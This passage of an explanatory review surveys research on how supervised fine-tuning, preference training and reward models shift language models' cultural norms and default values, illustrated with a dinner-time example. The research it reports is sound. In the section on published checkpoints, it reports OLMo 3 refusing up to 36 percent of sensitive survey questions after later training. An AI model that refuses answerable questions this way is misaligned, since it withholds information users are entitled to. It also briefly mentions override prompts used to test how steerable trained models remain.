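With a gap of 0.2, this chance is 55 percent. So if 55 of every 100 judges preferred "eight", the model could end up saying it 88 percent of the time, depending on how strongly it was trained and where it started.

| Strength (β) | Share of "eight" if it starts at 50% | Share of "eight" if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 5 | 73% | 40% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% |
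| 20 | 98% | 93% |

At a strength of 1, a model that started evenly balanced would reproduce the judges' split. If the judges had no preference between the two times, the gap would be zero and no amount of training would change the odds. But the formula describes an ideal end point that real training usually doesn't reach, and what a model learns from one question can also change its answers to others.

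### Training towards one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues tested how far one-sided training can shift a model's norms. They used CDEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions at opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, the team used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of a model towards each end. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and repeated it with a preference-training method on the first two. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

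With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the questions that weren't in the training data, well before the end of their first pass through it. Even models that had initially leaned the other way did this. The models also moved towards the trained side when they answered in their own words.

The models also became harder to steer. Before training, they would usually give either side's answer if the prompt described that side and told them to answer accordingly. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained answer whatever the prompt said. Preference training had the same effects, and they were larger when the penalty for change was weaker. For someone in Southtown, this would be worse than a Northtown default alone, because mentioning Southtown can correct an assistant that assumes eight o'clock only if the assistant still responds to that information.

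To find out why steering failed, the team asked the models which of the two actions expressed a given side. The models' ability to answer correctly, which the team calls recognition, declined about as fast as steering did, and mostly on the same questions. The team concluded that the models mainly failed to identify the requested answer, and only occasionally identified it but did not give it.

The recognition test may overstate how much the models lost. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched the right action to each side. A model that had learned to always pick the trained action would score zero, even if it still understood the difference. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the untrained action could still argue for it in their own words, but they lost this ability with more training.

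The team's repair attempt also suggests that the models still had much of the knowledge. The team gave the fully trained Llama models a little further training on recognition questions. Recognition and steering both rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. This small amount of training is unlikely to have taught the models a cultural outlook from scratch. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement in steering may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

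Developers could also try to prevent the problem by setting a target for how often each side should appear and penalising the model for straying from it, as Dierking and colleagues propose. The resulting split falls between the target and what ordinary preference training would produce. If the two have equal weight and the target is half and half, the 88-to-12 split in the dinner example becomes about 73 to 27. Someone would still have to choose the target, and a mixture of two towns' customs would be the wrong target for a question about one town.

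The experiment shows how much post-training can change a model, but the usual effect may be much smaller, because companies rarely train assistants on data this one-sided. The questions are about everyday life, but the answer key comes from a theory of values, so choosing the collectivist action does not show that a model knows or follows the customs of any community.

### What ordinary preference data does

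In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on popular datasets and saved checkpoints throughout training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning had large effects that appeared early. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The models were picking up the stances in their examples. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca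 were supportive. Developers mostly use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, so they could easily change a model's stance on immigration without meaning to.

The team then applied three preference-training methods, using two common sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the resulting changes as minimal or absent, which is true of many but not all of their figures. On UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers about abortion rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method. For climate change it rose by 1 to 27 points, and 27 points is not much less than the largest effects of supervised fine-tuning.

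Bhatia and colleagues think preference training usually had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same stance and differed mostly in tone, length or style. To test this, they had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked the same stance as preferred for every prompt.

With these contrasting pairs, direct preference optimization raised Llama-3-3B's supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. When the pairs favoured opposing answers, the model moved only part of the way towards them, because it had rarely given such answers beforehand. Another method, SimPO, raised support by 15 points. The method that uses a separate reward model hardly changed the model's stance either way, but it had more effect when the team weakened the penalty for change. Contrasting data can therefore shift a model's values, but how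 far depends on the method and its settings.

### Whether the order of stages matters

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled both the balance of opinions in the data and the order of the stages. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. From these they built 11 training sets, in which one group's answers made up 0 percent of the examples, then 10 percent, and so on up to 100. They scored the trained models by

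agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's majority answer. If 70 percent of the examples favor Democrats and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.9, it has exaggerated the majority by 0.2.

Every model began with supervised fine-tuning. Some stopped there, while others went on to direct preference optimization, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, the model produces several answers to the same question and learns from the differences in their rewards.

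All five training routes, including supervised fine-tuning alone, exaggerated the majority on questions the training had covered. So preference training isn't the only stage that can turn a small majority into a large one. Routes that ended with GRPO exaggerated it least. On questions the training hadn't covered, the models still leaned towards the majority's side, but less strongly. Letting the models reason before answering kept their agreement close to the balance in the data.

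The team also tried to undo an existing lean. They started with 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples brought every copy to equal agreement with both parties. Direct preference optimization on balanced pairs left the copies close to their starting points. To reach equal agreement, the most extreme ones needed pairs that clearly favored the other party. Some copies that went through GRPO never reached equal agreement, whatever the mixture of examples.

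These results suggest that the stage that introduced a norm may not be the stage where it is easiest to change. Suppose supervised fine-tuning gives a model a strong Northtown default, and balanced preference training leaves it in place. The checkpoints would correctly show that the default arose in supervised fine-tuning, but the developer might still be able to remove it during preference training by using pairs that favor Southtown.

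A model's training history can also affect its behavior in ways its final score does not show. Some copies of Llama leaned Republican after two stages of training. Prompts meant to override their answers changed 10 percent of answers from copies that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2 percent from copies that had already leaned Republican by then.

### Contrast in the preference data

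The findings are consistent if the effect of preference training depends on how much the preferred and rejected answers differ on the point in question. Dierking and colleagues made every comparison a choice between two values, and Liu and colleagues made every comparison a choice between two groups' opinions. Both saw large effects. Bhatia and colleagues saw small effects with ordinary comparisons and, for some methods, larger effects when they increased the contrast between the answers. In terms of the formula, when the answers don't differ on a custom, there is no reward gap on that custom for training to enlarge.

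This may also explain why Durmus and colleagues saw little effect from varying the amount of preference training. Santurkar and colleagues compared base models with tuned ones, so supervised fine-tuning could have caused some or all of the difference they saw.

Ordinary preference data probably contains little contrast between everyday norms. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the cultural content of several public training sets. The model found such content in 65 percent of the web documents sampled from pretraining data, 12 percent of the prompts in a supervised fine-tuning dataset, 18 percent of those in the preference dataset UltraFeedback, and under 1 percent of those in a reasoning dataset. Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline through post-training, although by these figures cultural content is more common in the preference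 data than in the supervised data.

The model's cultural labels are rough. For English texts, their agreement with those of most human annotators was only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect. More importantly, the labels describe the prompts and don't show whether the two answers to each prompt differ on a custom. If one in ten of UltraFeedback's cultural prompts came with answers that favored different customs, fewer than 2 percent of all its pairs would teach a model which custom to prefer.

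*CARE* (2025) reports that training on comparisons designed to contrast good and bad answers about a culture improved models' answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture more than training on general preference sets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs. This training did not fix the weaknesses of weaker models, and the paper concludes that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. An auditor who sees better answers after such training should therefore not assume that the model learned new customs, because it may have become more likely to use what it already knew.

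The gains can also be uneven. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), supervised fine-tuning with culture-specific preference data raised the Jais model's average score in Arabic from 3.54 to 4.43 but lowered Qwen's from 3.98 to 3.57. A different method raised Qwen's score to 4.47. Because Jais improved through supervised fine-tuning, gains from preference data are not always evidence about preference training.

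Judges who care only about style may still change a model's norms by accident. If they prefer fuller answers, for example, a model may learn to mention more countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues linked the rise in American answers among tuned models to longer lists.

### What published checkpoints show

Some developers publish a checkpoint from every training stage, so researchers can study ordinary training without building special data. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", to which 95 percent of the answers were "oak". In three training pipelines with published checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning moved models the most towards the answers that all models tend to share, and later stages changed little. Saying "oak" doesn't follow any country's norms, but a question about when to arrive for dinner also has several reasonable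 answers if it doesn't name a place. A model could well settle on one of them during supervised fine-tuning.

*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing norms across countries. It compared models' answers with surveys of values and political opinions in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions were on sensitive subjects, such as gay rights and domestic violence. The larger OLMo 3 model refused 9 percent of these after supervised fine-tuning, 19 percent after direct preference optimization and 36 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the increase therefore came from the final stage, which is not preference training.

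When the model did answer, its accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 with direct preference optimization and then stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average. Zahraei and colleagues take this as a sign that later training stops a model from expressing what it knows without damaging that knowledge. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because the model answered a different set of questions at each stage. If it started refusing questions it used to get wrong, its accuracy could stay level even if it knew less.

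The refusals are clear, and an auditor who discarded them would miss the largest change in these results. Questions about dinner times are unlikely to cause many refusals, but questions about kissing or flirting might, so an audit should count refusals separately at each checkpoint.

### Local norms against the user's own wishes

*Whose Norms?* is unusual in directly testing how tuning affects a model's everyday norms. Each item describes a social situation in which a local norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. In one, people in Ethiopia share a stew called doro wat from a common dish, but a diner would be more comfortable with a separate portion. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. Since the prompt offers both actions, the test mainly measures which one the model endorses and provides little evidence of what it knows.

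Tuning moved some families of models towards personal preferences and others towards the local norm. The tuned version of Llama chose personal preferences much more often than its base version, and Qwen did so slightly more often. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norm, Mistral the most. The tuned Mistral model almost always followed the norm, even when both people in the situation wanted to ignore it.

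The comparison covers only base and finished models, so it can't show which training stage caused the shifts. The developers also used different data, and all the prompts were in English. Some of the change may come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions, which base models often answer badly.

A model can also shift towards the norm without moving closer to the community's views. When 200 people from five countries judged similar situations, they agreed with each other least about situations set in their own country. A model that always chose the norm would not reflect that disagreement.

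### The missing study of everyday norms

Most of the evidence about training stages concerns opinions or values.

| Work | What it measures | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Opinions, language skills | Base, supervised and preference-trained, with one supervised version missing |
| Dierking and colleagues | Values behind everyday decisions | Many checkpoints within each type of training |
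| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances on political and social topics | Base, supervised and preference-trained |
| Liu and colleagues | American opinions by party, education and religion | Supervised and later stages, in several orders |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Values and political opinions in 16 countries | Base, supervised, preference-trained and final |
| *Whose Norms?* | Endorsement of everyday norms | Base and finished only |

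No published study seems to have followed a model's everyday norms through supervised fine-tuning and preference training separately. The results for opinions suggest what such a study might find, but they can't replace it, because supervised examples may contain many political questions and almost none about dinner guests. In that case, a model's default norms about dinner guests could come mostly from its base version.

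An auditor could fill the gap with the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3. Each checkpoint would rate the everyday scenarios that Eriksson and colleagues used in 90 societies, both for named societies and with no society named. If the accuracy of the ratings for named societies changed between training stages, this would suggest a change in what the model knows or can express. If only the ratings with no society named changed, the model's default norms would have changed. Asking the same questions in several languages would show whether better language skills explain any improvement.

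The auditor would then train two copies of the same supervised checkpoint to test whether the judges' choices between customs had caused a change. The first copy would train on the developer's comparisons, except those in which the two answers favor different customs. The second would keep those comparisons but leave out an equal number of others, so that both copies had the same amount of training. If only the second copy moved towards American norms, the judges' choices between customs would be the likely cause. If both moved equally far, the auditor would have to look for the cause in something else the judges rewarded, such as style or length.

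## Whose judgements go into preference data, and what happens when they change?

If judges' choices between customs shift a model's default, a developer could try changing the judges. That requires knowing who they were, which is easier to find out for some older models than for current ones.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the people who compared summaries for an early OpenAI project varied in nationality, age and education, but were more likely to be white and American. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, and told them to judge answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI's own account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), includes a table of the contractors' nationalities,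 but the data came from a voluntary survey. Only 19 people answered a satisfaction survey sent with it, so the table may leave out many of the contractors.

Even a complete table of nationalities wouldn't show whose norms the judgements reflect. A contractor from Southtown may prefer "arrive at eight" because the instructions seem to favour it, and OpenAI revised those instructions as the project went on. Since then, ChatGPT's users have also been able to rate its answers, and by January 2024 they could do so from 193 countries. That figure doesn't show how many people in each country rated answers, or how OpenAI used their ratings.

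Researchers have built more varied preference datasets. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries (Chua, Lee and colleagues, *Hidden Consensus*, 2026), but its conversations are in English. In Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where judges disagree. The team also deliberately varied the candidate answers, because a model's usual answers are too similar to reveal what people prefer.

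Other preference data contains no human judgements. GPT-4 ranked the answers in UltraFeedback, and the preferences in OpenOrca rest only on the assumption that GPT-4's answers are better than Llama's. Developers have machine-translated both sets into other languages, so a model can learn from thousands of Arabic preferences that no Arabic speaker expressed.

Comparable details about the judges behind today's leading assistants are hard to find. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the models' behavior but not who judged their answers. An outside auditor who finds a Northtown default therefore usually can't tell whether most judges came from Northtown, whether judges from elsewhere followed Northtown's instructions, or whether another model did the judging. The auditor also can't check whether the judges ever had to choose between two customs, or how the developer handled disagreements.

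### Auditing a reward model directly

An auditor with access to the reward model can measure what it learned without knowing whose judgements it was trained on. The auditor gives it a question about when guests arrive in Southtown and two answers that differ only in the time, because reward models also respond to length and tone. If "nine" scores higher, the reward model favors the local custom when the question names the town. The auditor can then remove the town's name from the question to see which custom the model favors by default.

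Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a large test of this kind, called CARB. It has 8,576 questions in ten languages, covering everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. For each question, the reward model must pick the one fitting answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent. Language models wrote the fitting answers from accurate notes about the culture and the others from notes about a different culture, such as American or Mexican material for a question about China.

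The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5 percent, with 83 percent in German, 72 in English and 70 in Arabic. Each language has its own questions, so these scores can't show which culture it handles best. Seven of the top ten were ordinary chat models that Zhang and colleagues had instructed to act as judges and consider cultural awareness. Conventional reward models, by contrast, only output a score, so part of the chat models' lead may come from the instructions.

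The answer key and the mix of questions also limit what the scores mean. People who checked a sample agreed with each other only 72 percent of the time on whether the "fitting" answers were appropriate. Only 2,080 of the questions concern everyday knowledge, so a good overall score could come mostly from recognising insults and idioms.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the reward models respond to. They took 100 answers in each of three languages and altered either the cultural content or something superficial, such as the wording, the language or the mention of the country. Changing the content had the largest effect in three of the ten reward models, while the other seven reacted more to superficial changes. Training an assistant with one of those seven could teach it to mention Southtown often without getting Southtown's customs right.

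In a separate test, the team kept each question in its original language and translated only the answer. The reward models scored the same content differently in different languages, and the size of the difference depended on the language of the question. A reward model built on the Chinese model Qwen was most consistent with Chinese questions, while two others leaned towards English. Some of this is reasonable, because people who ask in Arabic usually want a reply in Arabic. Translating the question as well would be a fairer test of whether a reward model treats languages equally.

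A lower score in one language also doesn't necessarily affect training, because training depends on the differences in score between answers to the same question. Suppose a reward model gives "nine" 2.0 and "eight" 1.6 when someone asks about Southtown in Northtown's language. If both scores are 0.9 lower in Southtown's language, the gap is still 0.4 and training favors "nine" just as strongly. If both answers score 1.1 instead, there is no gap, and training in that language no longer teaches the custom. For each language, an auditor should report the gap between answers that fit the custom and answers that don't, rather than the raw scores.

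A reward model's preferences may not carry over to the assistant trained with it, as Ryan and colleagues found with Starling's ranking of countries. Zhang and colleagues, however, found evidence that a reward model's cultural skill does carry over. They trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models, then tested the resulting assistants on BLEnD and other cultural questions. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the assistants' results, while their scores on a general multilingual test of reward models explained less than 10 percent, though the reward models also differed in size and training data.

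### How a varied pool can give one town's answer

Recruiting judges from more places doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect all of those places. Suppose a developer recruits ten judges from three towns and has them rank three answers to a question about when a guest should arrive for dinner at eight. The question doesn't name a town.

| Judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
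| 4 from Northtown | Eight | Half past eight | Nine |
| 3 from Westbridge | Half past eight | Nine | Eight |
| 3 from Southtown | Nine | Half past eight | Eight |

If the developer counts first choices, "eight" wins with four votes, although six of the ten judges like it least. If the developer compares the answers in pairs, "half past eight" beats "eight" by six to four and "nine" by seven to three. Whether Northtown's custom or Westbridge's wins therefore depends on how the developer counts, and Southtown's loses either way. Recruiting 1,000 judges in the same proportions would not change either result.

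A reward model still scores the answers that fewer raters preferred, so they don't disappear immediately. But strong training can make the language model give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is small.

Chua and colleagues looked for this kind of loss in Malaysia. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 questions on local matters such as religion, language and work. Each question had three answers and three judges, who could accept any number of the answers. For 79 percent of the questions, at least two judges accepted more than one answer. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the rest. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted some practical advice, but two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and office habits.

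The 79 percent figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the questions would have had more than one answer with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in several answers. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so the study shows what a single-winner rule would discard but not how much a real assistant would lose.

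Asking judges what is acceptable, as well as what is best, would preserve more of this information. Recording where each judge lives would also help. The developer could then use Southtown judges' answers for questions about Southtown and, when a question names no place, give people in all three judges' towns an answer such as "it depends where you are".

### Reward models for one country

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did this with PRISM's data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a general reward model and dropped most of the comparisons on which it already agreed with a country's annotators. They then gave each remaining comparison the weight

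w = min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1),

where r₊ and r₋ are the general model's scores for the answers that the annotator preferred and rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a comparison has a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 points higher. The country's reward model therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements.

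These are the average shares of new comparisons on which a reward model agreed with the country's annotators, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| Starting reward model | No further training | Ordinary training on the country's data | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

With OpenAssistant, most of the gain came from using the country's data at all, and the new method added about 1 point. With the larger Tülu 3, neither kind of training made much difference. The selection of comparisons did matter for OpenAssistant. In a separate check, the method scored 63.7 percent, and a random selection of the same size scored 60.3 percent.

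The "steered" reward models also remained close to the general one. Where a country's annotators had disagreed with the general model, the OpenAssistant version in the table matched the annotators' preferences only 29 percent of the time. Oh and colleagues don't consider a higher figure necessarily better, because strong disagreements may be mistakes or reflect extreme views. This caution makes sense for PRISM's controversial topics, but it could be harmful for everyday norms. If a general reward model strongly favours telling guests to arrive at eight, Southtown's judges will disagree sharply with it, and the method will give their judgements almost no weight.

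All the training data was in English, and Oh and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for preferences in Spanish or Hebrew. Chileans who chat with an AI model in English may also differ from other Chileans. The study tested only reward models, so it doesn't show whether an assistant trained with one would give advice that better reflects Chilean preferences.

### Native judgement or more of the language?

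*CARE* tests a more direct change of judges. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers rated nine models' answers to questions about their own and other cultures, in their own languages. Native speakers found questions about norms by searching social media for posts about culture shock, so the set favors customs that surprise people. The team used the best- and worst-rated answers to each question as preference data to train four small models. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to new questions from 1 to 10, and its grades correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

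Averaged over the four models, the scores rose by this many points:

| Type of question | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cultural commonsense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Opinions on cultural topics | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Foods, places and other specific things | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Proverbs, slang and language | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Every model improved on norms in all three cultures, although some gains were tiny and each category had only 30 test questions per culture. The published examples name the country, as in a question about whether people in China may address their elders by first name. The gains are therefore evidence about what models can say about a named country, but they don't show a change in the norms models apply when no country is named.

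Several things could have caused the gains: the native speakers' judgement, the cultural subject matter, or simply more training in the language. CARE's comparisons with other training data help to separate them. These are the average changes in overall score for the same four models:

| Training data | Who judged the answers | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's comparisons | Native speakers | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
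| CARE's questions, with answers from the model being trained | A translation model | +0.41 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | GPT-4 | +0.34 | +0.08 | not tested |
| HelpSteer3, on general topics | People | not tested | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| CARE's written answers, with supervised fine-tuning | Nobody | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Extra Chinese preference data can't explain CARE's improvement in Chinese, because training on HelpSteer3, which has about 1,100 human comparisons of Chinese answers, lowered the scores. In Arabic, training on translated UltraFeedback produced three quarters of CARE's gain without any Arab judges or any focus on culture. Much of the Arabic improvement may therefore come from general training in answering well in Arabic.

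The second row comes closest to changing only the judges. Using CARE's questions with an automatic judge produced most of the gain in Arabic and Chinese, and the native speakers' ratings added only 0.04 to 0.17 points. The candidate answers differed too, so even this small advantage may not be due to the judges. A cleaner experiment would have outsiders rate the answers the native speakers rated, then train a second copy of each model on the outsiders' ratings.

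The subject of the comparisons matters as well as their language. In another CARE experiment, which kept the language and number of comparisons fixed, Llama-3.1-8B performed worse on Chinese and Arab culture when trained only on comparisons about foreign cultures than when local ones were included. A mixture of the two worked best.

If a model is weak in a language, though, training it on more text in that language can help far more than using better judges. CARE also tested Swallow, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on Japanese text and instructions. On Japanese social norms, the original model scored 2.5 out of 10 and Swallow scored 5.5. Preference training on the Japanese speakers' ratings then raised Swallow's score to 5.6.
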